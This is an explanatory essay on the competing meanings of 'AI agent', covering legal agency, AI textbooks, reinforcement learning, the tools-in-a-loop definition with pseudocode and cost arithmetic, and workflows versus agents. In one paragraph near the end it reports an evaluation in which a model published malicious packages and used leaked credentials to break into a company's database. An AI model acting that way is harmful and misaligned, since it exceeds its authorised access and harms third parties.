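# What "AI agent" means in industry, journalism and software engineering

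## Older meanings of "agent" and the parts of an AI agent today

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer program that uses artificial intelligence to carry out tasks for someone, often in several steps and by operating other software. People who build, sell and write about these programs disagree about which ones count as agents. Many software engineers mean a language model that keeps using tools until it reaches a goal. Companies often mean software that does a worker's job, which covers a different set of products. The word "agent" is much older than these programs. Lawyers, textbook authors and AI researchers had each given it a meaning before language models became common, and current usage retains traces of those meanings.

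Google Workspace Studio automates office work in Gmail, Drive, Sheets and similar programs. Google's launch announcement, *Now available* (2025), calls the things users build with it "AI agents" and describes them as going beyond "simple, rule-based automation" because they can reason through problems and adapt to new information. Google's help page for the same product calls them "flows". A flow has a starter, which is an event or a time (such as an email from a certain person, or 9 am every Monday); steps, which are the actions that follow; and variables, which carry information from one step to a later one. In its report on the launch, 9to5Google (2025) quoted an explanation that a variable could hold "the sender of the message that started the agent". The help page has the same phrase but ends it with "flow", so it looks as if someone at Google swapped the terms. Both terms were still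 in use in a list of links for administrators from August 2026, where Google (2026) offered one page for viewing "all flows" and another for setting up data protection "for Agents".

Both words are partly justified. One step of a flow can have Gemini, Google's language model, extract the action items from an email or draft a reply, which a fixed rule could hardly do. But the user sets the sequence of steps before the first email arrives. Google's advice on describing a task to the product gives "Notify me in Google Chat whenever I get an email from" a given address as a good example, and "Handle emails from" that address as a bad one. A manager might give a human assistant the second instruction and leave the assistant to work out what handling involves. Someone who uses "agent" to mean "software that does office chores for me" can call a flow an agent, while someone who uses it to mean "software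 that works out its own next step" will refuse, even if they agree on every fact about the product.

### The parts of a present-day system

Most of the systems in dispute have a large language model (LLM, or "the model") at their centre. This is a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that responds to text. Because it produces only text, it cannot search the web, change a file or pay a bill by itself. Engineers therefore surround it with ordinary software, the harness, and supply tools, which are functions that the harness can run. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The programmer Simon Willison describes this arrangement in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), and adds that the process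 needs a stopping condition, a rule that ends it.

Suppose a user types a request to find a free hour next week for a meeting with a colleague, and to book it.

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with some standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model outputs a tool call to look up both calendars.
3. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends the whole of it to the model again.
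4. The model, whose input now includes the calendar entries, outputs a second tool call to create an event on Tuesday at ten.
5. The harness creates the event, perhaps after asking the user to approve it, and adds the confirmation. The model then outputs a closing message with no tool call in it, and the harness stops.

The text that the model receives at each step is its context. The context grows with every round and serves as short-term memory. In step 4, for example, the model can use the calendar entries only because they are in its input. For memory that outlasts the task, Willison suggests more tools that store notes and fetch them later.

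The limit on a model's context affects how engineers build agents. In *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, Willison quotes a June 2025 account by the AI company Anthropic of its research product. The software cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the lead agent saved its plan in a separate store. It also passed parts of the search to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives a task, each with its own context. Anthropic reported that this kind of system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

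A Google flow has most of these parts too: a model, actions that software can run, and surrounding code that runs them. But the flow's author arranges the order of the steps in an editor beforehand, whereas in the calendar example the model's output at each round determines what happens next.

### A person who acts for another

Outside computing, the familiar agent is a person, such as a travel agent, an estate agent or an actor's agent. The legal definition is stricter. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, agency arises when a principal and an agent both consent to the agent acting for the principal while remaining "subject to the principal's control". The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. The agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the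 principal wishes.

Software fits only part of the legal definition. A program can act on a user's behalf and under the user's control, but the definition requires two persons who both consent, and it is hard to see what consent or loyalty would mean for a program. In product names, "agent" keeps the legal idea of delegation, in which a user hands over a task for something else to do.

Software companies took up that idea early. IBM, in a white paper of the 1990s, described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy", using some knowledge of the user's goals. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser of the University of Memphis were doubtful about the phrase. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, asked whether "some degree of independence" could stretch to a payroll program,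 and what one should say if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. (A flow that starts every Monday at nine raises the same question thirty years later.)

The commercial image of the agent goes back further still. In Zito's *Steve Jobs* (1984), an interview for Access Magazine, the chairman of Apple described the computers of the day as tools that respond to what people ask. He predicted that the next stage would be computers as "agents", as if there were "a little person inside that box" who anticipates what you want and guides you through large amounts of information. He expected this to start maturing in the late 1980s or early 1990s. Apple later made a video of the idea for a speech by its chief executive, John Sculley. Willison (2024), in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, describes the tablet-style computer it shows, which has an agent named Phil.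 The video was part of a vision of agents that talk with their users, do research and manage calendars.

By the mid-1990s there were also market forecasts for agents. *Intelligent agents* (1995), a survey by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that became a standard reference, cites a prediction by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth about $3.5 billion by 2000. The survey opens with imagined scenes, one of which could come from a product demonstration today: a digital assistant learns from an email that a conference has accepted its user's paper, and looks into travel arrangements without being asked. Wooldridge and Jennings added that they did not claim such systems were imminent.

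### Anything that acts in an environment

AI textbooks use the word much more broadly, and an agent doesn't have to act on anyone else's behalf. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of their textbook, define an agent as "something that acts in an environment". Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries. The first edition of the book, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, also included the wind, gravity and a lamp.

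Poole and Mackworth single out purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and act to reach them, and call everything else "nature". They treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption that suits some problems and not others. For example, it may help to model a drug-sniffing dog as having goals. They set stricter requirements for acting "intelligently", so calling something an agent does not imply that it is intelligent. An agent acts intelligently, to a greater or lesser degree, when its actions suit its circumstances and goals, take account of both short-term and long-term consequences, and change with experience.

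The other definition that students are likely to meet comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. As Franklin and Graesser quote it, an agent is anything that "can be viewed as" taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that this excludes nothing, because every program is an agent if any input counts as sensing and any output counts as acting. The objection is sound against a definition meant to separate agents from non-agents, but Russell and Norvig wrote that the notion was "meant to be a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into those two groups.

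Franklin and Graesser did want to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. The payroll program does not meet this definition, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, as Franklin and Graesser admit. They conclude that the class is too large to be very useful without further requirements, such as learning or the ability to communicate.

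### The learner in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, "agent" has a precise technical meaning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the field, defines the agent as "the learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over the long run, not just the next reward.

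One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Depending on its battery level, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. The agent is only the part of the robot that chooses among the three actions, because Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, and that usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. Under the same rule, the agent in an LLM system would be the model alone, without the harness and tools, but a customer who buys "an agent" expects all three.

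Sutton and Barto say in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their words mean something to a wider audience. This was a reasonable choice for a textbook, but it added another meaning to a word that already had several. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) illustrates the result with two recent papers from the same AI conference that both have "agent" in the title. One links several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while the other trains agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as hide and seek.

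### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings tried to bring some order to the usage of their own day by separating two notions. What they call the weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, covers hardware or (more usually) software with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
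- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- **Pro-activeness:** it does more than respond; it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

An agent's environment need not be physical. One example is the "softbot", a software robot whose effectors are typed commands that change files and whose sensors are commands that report what is there. Some of today's coding agents work similarly.

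The strong notion keeps all four properties and also requires that researchers describe or build the system with concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and in some projects emotion. The word "strong" does not refer to greater independence or capability.

Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that an agent is a system "most conveniently described" in terms of beliefs and goals. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Nobody talks this way, because we understand the switch well enough to explain it mechanically and the description "does not buy us anything". But the mechanical account of a complicated computer system may be too long to use, and then a description in terms of beliefs and goals can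 be the simplest one that fits. Wooldridge and Jennings add that the more we know about a system, the less we need such explanations. This implies, though they don't quite say so, that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on who is describing it, so an engineer who has read the code and a user who has not could reasonably differ over the same program.

Bent credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first treatment of agency as a spectrum. That seems generous, since they describe two ways of using the word "agent" and offer no scale between them.

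They also acknowledged how little agreement there was. They reported Carl Hewitt's remark, at a workshop on distributed AI, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers in general. Bent traces the word's first indexed appearance in AI to a 1973 paper by Hewitt and two colleagues, who described the "actor" in their model of computation as "an active agent which plays a role on cue".

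Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that if many people are building useful things, it hardly matters that they disagree over "potentially trivial terminological details". But they worried that without discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They expected this to confuse other researchers, and did not mention buyers or newspaper readers.

A year later, Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind. Willison asked people on Twitter for their definitions and collected 211, which Gemini sorted into 13 groups. In September 2025 he quoted Hewitt's remark again, but said that engineers might finally have a definition they could share: an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The same year, Bent thought the word needed redefining.

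## Tools in a loop, the engineers' definition

The tools-in-a-loop definition describes a program short enough to write out. Some version of it runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which are coding agents (agents that write and run code). In pseudocode, which is code for people to read and not for a computer to run, the loop looks like this:

```
 1  context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
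 2  repeat up to max_steps times:
 3      reply = model(context)
 4      context = context + reply
 5      if reply contains no tool call:
 6          return reply
 7      if the tool call is permitted:
 8          result = run(tool call)
 9      else: result = "permission denied"
10      context = context + result
11  return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

Line 1 builds the starting context. Each tool description gives the tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes. In Codex, the starting context also includes the current folder, the folders Codex may write to, and instructions on when to ask the user for permission, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

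Line 2 limits the number of passes, and line 3 sends the model the entire context. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness must resend everything that came before because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

Line 4 adds the model's output to the context, and line 5 checks that output for a tool call. In Willison's toy version of the check, the model has instructions to end its output with the function name `get_weather` and a city, inside a pair of tags, if it needs the weather. The harness searches the output for the tags, runs the function and sends the temperature back to the model. Sean Goedecke built a coding agent this way on GPT-3 in 2023, before model companies offered tool calls as a standard feature. He had to ask the model for structured output and write code to parse it. If the harness finds no tool call, line 6 returns the output to the user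 and the program ends.

People can restrict the system at lines 7 to 9. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code's loop, a blocked tool call produces a rejection message instead of a result. The model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. Line 10 adds the result to the context, and the program returns to line 3.

Line 11 runs only if the limit is reached first. Anthropic also lets developers set a limit in dollars. The harness can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so spending can exceed the limit by that cost, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop.

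These lines don't check whether the goal has been met. The loop ends when the model produces text without a tool call. That text may be a correct report, a false one or, as Bolin points out, a question for the user. GitHub's *The agent loop* distinguishes between the loop ending and the task being complete. Copilot CLI always sends one signal when the loop ends, but it sends a second, "task complete", only if the model explicitly triggers it. If the second signal is missing while Copilot is working unattended, the program inserts a message telling the model that it isn't done and restarts the loop. The goal in the engineers' definition is therefore text in the context, and whether the loop stops at the right moment depends mostly on the model.

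### One failing test in six model calls

Suppose a shop's software should take 10% off any order of 100 euros or more, and one of its 24 tests fails. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The token counts below are made-up round numbers. The context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 after each call.

| Call | What the model writes | What the harness does | Tokens the model reads |
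|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to run the tests | Runs them and appends the output: 23 pass, but an order of exactly 100 costs 100 when it should cost 90 | 4,000 |
| 2 | A tool call to search the project for "discount" | Runs the search and appends the names of two files | 5,500 |
| 3 | A tool call to read one of them, `pricing.py` | Appends the file's text, which includes `if total > 100` | 7,000 |
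| 4 | A tool call to change `>` to `>=` on that line | Edits the file, after asking the programmer if the settings require it, and appends a confirmation | 8,500 |
| 5 | A tool call to run the tests again | Runs them and appends the output: 24 pass | 10,000 |
| 6 | A short report that the discount now applies at exactly 100, with no tool call | Shows the report to the programmer and stops | 11,500 |

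The harness contains no code about discounts, and the same eleven lines could handle a request to rename a file. The fourth call can produce a sensible edit because by then the context includes the failure message and the faulty line. If the edit had broken another test, the fifth result would have included the new failure, and the sixth output would probably have been another tool call instead of a report.

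The number of calls isn't fixed either. Anthropic's documentation shows a similar repair that takes four calls, because the model generates requests for two files in one output and for both an edit and a test run in a later one. A limit of two passes would have stopped that repair before the edit.

### The cost of rereading

The last column of the table adds up quickly, because every call reads the earlier material again. If the starting context has *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, the first call reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *d*, the third reads *c* + 2*d*, and the *n*th reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Over *n* calls the model reads the starting context *n* times. It reads the added material in amounts of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* − 1 steps' worth, which sum to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. So:

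total tokens read = *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 4,000, *d* = 1,500 and *n* = 6, the total is 24,000 + 22,500 = 46,500 tokens, although the model reads no more than 11,500 in any single call. With sixty calls, the total is 2,895,000, or about 62 times as much reading for ten times as many calls. These figures are illustrative. Real steps vary in size (one large file can add thousands of tokens), and the formula leaves out the price of the text the model writes.

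It also ignores caching, which makes a large difference in practice. When the beginning of a context exactly matches one the provider recently processed, the provider can reuse the earlier computation and charge less for that part. With perfect caching, only 11,500 of the 46,500 tokens in the example would need fresh computation. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the work of running the model grows linearly with conversation length instead of quadratically.

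A harness therefore avoids changing anything it has already sent. If the user changes the permission settings halfway through, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the old one unchanged. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match.

Caching does not help with the limit on context size. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex and Claude Code compact it by replacing older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary.

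### How the definition spread

Researchers used the loop before anyone defined agents by it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) connected a Google language model, PaLM-540B, to Wikipedia through three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer and ended the task. The researchers wrote a few worked examples that cycled through thought, action and observation, and put them in the model's prompt. The model continued the pattern on new questions.

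The results were mixed. On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, ReAct did slightly worse (27.4% compared with 29.4%). In the samples of HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model frequently kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. The best scores on both tests came from combining the two methods. One combination switched to reasoning alone if ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever.

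Yao and colleagues used "agent" in the reinforcement learning sense, for something that receives observations and selects actions. In their notation, the context is the list of all observations and actions so far, which line 10 of the pseudocode builds up. A "thought" is an extra kind of action that changes only the context.

In November 2023 Josh Bickett posted a meme that, as Willison describes it, shows a bell curve of IQ scores with the question "What is an AI agent?" A stressed face in the middle has an elaborate flowchart of sensors, effectors, a critic and a problem generator. The calm figures at both ends answer "An LLM in a loop with an objective", a definition that does not mention tools.

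Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, says that agents "are typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". That sentence describes how engineers usually build agents, but the article's formal definition depends on whether the model or prewritten code directs the process.

Chip Huyen, who wrote the textbook *AI Engineering*, often appears in this history, but her definition is broader. Huyen (2025) uses Russell and Norvig's textbook definition and adds that a system "doesn't need access to external tools to be an agent". The wording about the loop comes from Willison, who recommended her guide that January and summarised her agents as LLM systems that plan an approach and then run tools in a loop until they achieve a goal. His summary fits her examples well. In one, a system asked to project a product's sales fetches past figures from a database,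 finds them insufficient, fetches data on marketing campaigns and only then answers.

The short definition that caught on came from Hannah Moran of Anthropic at the company's developer conference in May 2025. Willison was there, growing irritated that speakers in every talk used "agents" dozens of times without defining the word. In a workshop called *Prompting for Agents*, Moran said that at Anthropic "agents are models using tools in a loop". She explained that the developers give the agent a task and let it work continuously, using tools as it sees fit and updating its decisions based on the results, until the task is complete.

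Two weeks later Solomon Hykes, a founder of the software company Docker, told another conference that an AI agent is "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". His diagram had arrows for action and feedback between the model and the environment, and a box marked "Stop". Willison called this the best definition he had seen, because it combined the loop with the textbook idea of an agent as something that acts in an environment.

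In August 2025 he still called "agent" "infuriatingly vague" and accepted it only with a prefix, as in "asynchronous coding agent". In September he adopted "tools in a loop to achieve a goal" for his own writing. He had considered adding "set by a user" after "goal" but left it out because another model can set a subagent's goal.

Willison's evidence that engineers had converged on a definition was that in recent weeks he had been able to use the word in conversation without explaining it. He talks to a lot of engineers, so his impression should carry some weight, but it is not a survey. Earlier that year *Agent Engineering*, an essay in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, sorted more than 250 replies to his request for definitions and found six recurring elements: tools, goals, control of the program's flow by the model, multi-step planning, long-running memory, and delegated authority.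 Only the first, a model with tools, was something "everyone agrees on".

### Usage in 2026

Documentation from 2026 supports Willison's judgement, at least for people who build coding agents. Bolin's article begins its explanation by saying that the agent loop is "at the heart of every AI agent". GitHub and Anthropic describe the same cycle in their instructions for developers. Willison repeats his definition almost word for word in *What is agentic engineering?*, a guide from March 2026, and limits it to "the field of Large Language Models".

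These engineers agree on the loop but not on which part of it is the agent. Moran's agents are models. In Willison's guide, the agent is the software that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and feeds back the results. Bolin likewise writes of "our agent (or 'harness')". A user who switches Codex to a different model has replaced the agent in Moran's sense but not in Bolin's. The difference seldom causes engineers trouble, because they can tell from context which part someone means. It could matter more when someone asks which company's product made a mistake, since one company may supply the model and another the harness.

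"Loop" has also come to mean an outer loop that starts the agent repeatedly. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describes the practice as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of telling an agent to check a proposed code change every five minutes and respond to reviewers' comments. In another kind of outer loop, a second model checks whether the agent has met a stated condition each time it tries to stop, and sends it back to work if it hasn't. This adds the goal test that the basic loop lacks. An engineer who says "I have an agent running in a loop" may therefore mean the eleven lines above or a schedule wrapped around them.

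### What the definition has going for it

Anyone who can read a program's code can check whether it sends tool results back to a model and calls the model again. Most definitions of an agent leave more room for argument, because people who know exactly how a system works can still disagree about whether it has "some degree of independence" or pursues its own agenda. Often the logs are enough to identify the loop. In Copilot CLI, each pass through the loop is exactly one call to the model, which the program records with a start and an end marker. A developer can count the passes with a single command, and GitHub states that there are no hidden calls for planning or evaluation. Customers who can't see a closed product's code or logs have to infer the loop from whatever the product displays while it works.

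Programmers can also write a program from this definition, which they couldn't do from "an autonomous system that gets work done". Willison estimates that a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model, though he adds that a good one is "a great deal more work". Anthropic advises developers to write "simple agentic loops" when evaluating their tools, and explains that these are while-loops that alternate between model calls and tool calls.

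The tools-in-a-loop definition is useful for translating other people's descriptions of agents. In May 2025 the French AI company Mistral described its agents as "autonomous systems powered by large language models" that can plan, use tools and take actions to achieve specific goals. Simon Willison interpreted this as a system prompt (the standing instructions) plus tools running in a loop. His description is less impressive, but developers can use it to compare Mistral's product with another company's.

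The definition also doesn't depend on any claim about minds. Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion of agency required researchers to describe a system in terms of belief and intention, which this definition does not. Even "to achieve a goal", the part that sounds most human, means for Willison only that the loop has a stopping condition. GitHub calls its harness "purely mechanical": the program runs the tools the model requests, then calls the model again. GitHub also calls the model "the decision-maker" on the same page, so engineers do use some human vocabulary, but the definition doesn't depend on it. Philosophers who disagree about whether models have beliefs can therefore agree that Codex is an agent in this sense.

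### The objection about memory

Many people think an agent should have memory. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, wrote a much-quoted formula that defines an agent as an LLM plus memory, planning skills and tool use. OpenAI's 2025 working definition listed a model, instructions, tools and a runtime. Latent Space objected that it left out planning and memory, which have special roles in agents even if they can be classed as tools.

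Willison answers that the context already serves as short-term memory and that extra tools can supply long-term memory. Current products support his point. In the May 2025 workshop, Anthropic's staff described models that write notes to a file and read them later to get around the limit on their context. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions, `CLAUDE.md`, into every request, so it keeps them even after it has summarised the rest of the conversation. Tools can also support planning, as in Codex, where one built-in tool does nothing but update a plan.

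Keeping notes in a file is not the same as learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents could not yet do an employee's work, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". Willison partly agrees in his 2026 guide, writing that LLMs don't learn from their past mistakes but that coding agents can if people deliberately update the instructions and tools.

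This is a serious complaint about what the systems can do, but a poor reason to change the definition. The agent in the example didn't need to know anything about last week to fix the discount. If agents had to have long-term memory, that program would stop being an agent whenever someone deleted its notes, and hardly anyone who works with such programs would say it does.

### The objection about chatbots with search

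If someone asks a chatbot where to eat in Lisbon, it may run a search, read the results, search again with different words and then answer. That is a model using tools in a loop to achieve a goal, so the chatbot counts as an agent under this definition. Huyen accepts this, writing that "ChatGPT is an agent". People who want "agent" to mean something newer or more independent than a chatbot will find the definition much too broad.

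Huyen distinguishes read-only actions, such as looking up a bank balance, from write actions, such as making a transfer. Requiring an agent to have at least one tool for write actions would tighten the definition, but it would exclude the ReAct system, which could only read Wikipedia, and research agents that search for an hour and then produce a report. Both are about as central to the engineers' usage as any example. A minimum number of steps would be arbitrary, and the number can change with the question. The same chatbot may answer one question from its training in a single call and need five searches for the next. The definition therefore fits a particular run of a program better than it fits a product. Whether a whole product counts as an agent has to depend on what it can do, even if it doesn't do it every time.

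### The objection about capability and danger

The systems built on this loop have changed enormously since 2022, although the loop itself is nearly the same. Even within the ReAct paper, the loop's results depended heavily on the model. When Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained those models further on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct became the best.

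Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the harness, which includes the tools, context handling and memory, matters as much as the model. He thinks this helps explain why a model can seem far more capable in Claude Code or Codex than in an ordinary chat window.

Huyen calculates that a model that is right 95% of the time per step will get through ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, and through a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that no later step can repair an earlier one. Running tests and reading the failures in a loop is partly meant to allow such repairs, so real success rates should be higher where mistakes are easy to detect. With or without repairs, one program can almost always fail and another with the same loop almost always succeed, depending on how accurate each step is.

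The risks depend on the tools and on lines 7 to 9. An agent that can only search an encyclopedia can do little harm beyond giving a wrong answer. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Willison quotes in a post on running coding agents safely, that letting Claude run arbitrary commands can lead to lost data, a corrupted system or stolen files. It recommends that anyone who turns off the permission checks use a sealed-off environment without internet access. It can be hard to tell from outside which limits apply to an agent. In Codex, the restrictions described in the starting context apply only to Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

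Caimito Agile Life's *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), an essay from a software consultancy, describes an agent as "a model inside a software loop", but its list of parts includes permissions and memory as well as tools and a stopping condition. Its example is a cybersecurity evaluation, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which a model published malicious software packages and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. The evaluators had misconfigured the environment and left internet access open, and the model was running without the safeguards of the released products.

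The objection is correct that "tools in a loop" doesn't indicate how capable or dangerous a system is, just as "vehicle" doesn't indicate how fast something goes. That is a fault only if one expects a definition to serve as a safety assessment. Someone who learns that a product is an agent in this sense still has to find out which model it uses, what its tools can change, and who approves the changes.

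### An agent as a prompt with some tools

Some of the software programmers use to build agents defines the word differently. PydanticAI is a Python framework for writing programs around LLMs. When it came out in December 2024, Willison found that it used "agent" in the sense he calls "system prompt with bundled tools". Pydantic's documentation still says you can think of an agent as "a container", which can hold instructions, tools, the type of output the model must return, a default model and various settings. One example on the page is an agent with no tools. The code creates it by naming a model, asks it for the capital of Italy and prints the reply.

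Other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also use "agent" to mean a list of parts. OpenAI's *Agent definitions*, a page for developers, says that an agent packages a model and instructions with optional extras such as tools. Its "Calendar extractor" agent has no tools. It receives the sentence "Dinner with Priya and Sam on Friday" and returns the name, date and participants as structured data. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines an agent as "the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers, and skills" (MCP servers are programs that supply further tools, and skills are reusable instructions). Anthropic's staff also popularised the definition "models using tools in a loop", and OpenAI uses the word in that sense too.

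This usage is practical because a programmer who builds a system from several specialised components needs a name for each set of instructions and tools, to save it, reuse it or let one component pass a task to another. The framework supplies the same loop to every component, so programmers don't need to mention it in each definition. When a PydanticAI agent does have tools, running it starts the usual cycle of tool calls and results.

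Still, some real systems are agents in one usage but not the other. The calendar extractor is an agent by OpenAI's page but not by Willison's definition, since it has no tools and makes a single call. The number of agents also depends on the usage. In the container sense, a company can have a hundred agents in its files while none of them is running, and it can create another by saving a new set of instructions. In the loop sense, one set of instructions started ten times gives ten running agents. Anyone who reports a number of agents therefore has to say which kind they are counting, and people often don't. Willison's collection includes a May 2026 remark by Boris Mann that the phrase "11 AI agents" is as meaningless as saying that one has eleven spreadsheets or browser tabs.

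## Who decides the next step in workflows and agents

The tools-in-a-loop definition describes what a program does when it runs. *Building effective agents*, which Anthropic published in December 2024, instead defines agents by who sets the order of the steps. It divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which language models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A programmer writes a workflow's path in advance, whereas an agent's path depends on the model's output at each round. Google's flows are workflows in this sense, although Google's announcement calls them agents.

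Other engineers quickly adopted the distinction. The documentation for Spring AI, a framework for Java programmers, repeats it and supplies working code for the patterns, crediting Anthropic. Computer scientists also apply it to machines that don't use a language model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) doesn't count a robot that follows a preset trajectory as an agent, on the grounds that an agent has to generate its course of action while it runs.

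### Five kinds of workflow

Anthropic describes five common patterns, including prompt chaining, routing and parallelization. Prompt chaining splits a job into a fixed series of model calls, each of which works on the previous output. For example, one call writes an outline, code checks it, and another call writes the document. In routing, a model call sorts the input into categories, such as general questions, refund requests and technical support, and code sends each kind to its own prompts and tools. Parallelization runs several calls at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same question with a vote at the end.

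In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one model breaks a task into subtasks, gives them to other model calls and combines the results. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic suggests the second pattern for literary translation, where a critique may catch nuances that the draft missed.

These last two patterns don't fit the definition neatly. An orchestrator model chooses the subtasks at run time, and Anthropic says they "aren't pre-defined". Only the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining is fixed, so a model in a workflow can still have a good deal of choice. The evaluator-optimizer pattern contains a loop, but code determines that criticism follows each draft, so having a loop doesn't make a system an agent in Anthropic's sense.

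### One refund request, handled both ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that the kettle from order 58213 arrived cracked, and asks for the money back. The shop refunds damaged goods that cost up to 200 euros within 30 days of delivery. A programmer who builds a workflow for such requests might fix five steps:

1. A model call extracts the order number and the reason from the message.
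2. Code looks up the number in the shop's database.
3. Code checks the date and price against the refund rule.
4. Code pays the money back.
5. A second model call writes a reply to the customer.

To build an agent instead, the programmer writes the refund rule into the model's instructions and supplies four tools, which find an order by its number, list a customer's orders by email address, pay a refund, and pass a case to an employee. The harness then runs the usual loop. If the order number is right, the two systems do nearly the same thing, and the customer couldn't tell which one had answered. The agent's model requests the lookup, then the refund, and then writes the reply.

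Suppose the customer has swapped two digits, and the kettle was really order 58231. If order 58213 doesn't exist, the lookup comes back empty in both systems. If the programmer thought of this case and wrote a branch for it, the workflow asks the customer to check the number. Otherwise, it stops with an error or, worse, passes an empty record to step 3.

In the agent, the message "no such order" enters the model's context, and the model can then request a list of this customer's orders. The list shows a kettle, delivered on Tuesday, under number 58231. The agent can refund that order or ask the customer to confirm it, even though nobody wrote a rule about swapped digits.

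The agent looks less attractive if the lookup succeeds because 58213 is a real order for somebody else's lamp. A workflow will refund the stranger's lamp every time unless step 3 also compares email addresses, in which case it will stop every such request. The agent's context includes the word "lamp" and the other customer's address, so a good model will probably catch the mismatch. But it may not do so on every run, and the shop could learn little from ten successful trials about whether it would catch the mismatch on the thousandth.

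Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, illustrate this variation with a refund agent that can confirm that a returned item has arrived, restock it and pay the customer. On some runs the agent takes all three actions, and on others it only pays. The order can also vary, which matters if something interrupts the run. An agent that paid first may have refunded an item that never came back, while one that restocked first may leave the customer waiting for a refund.

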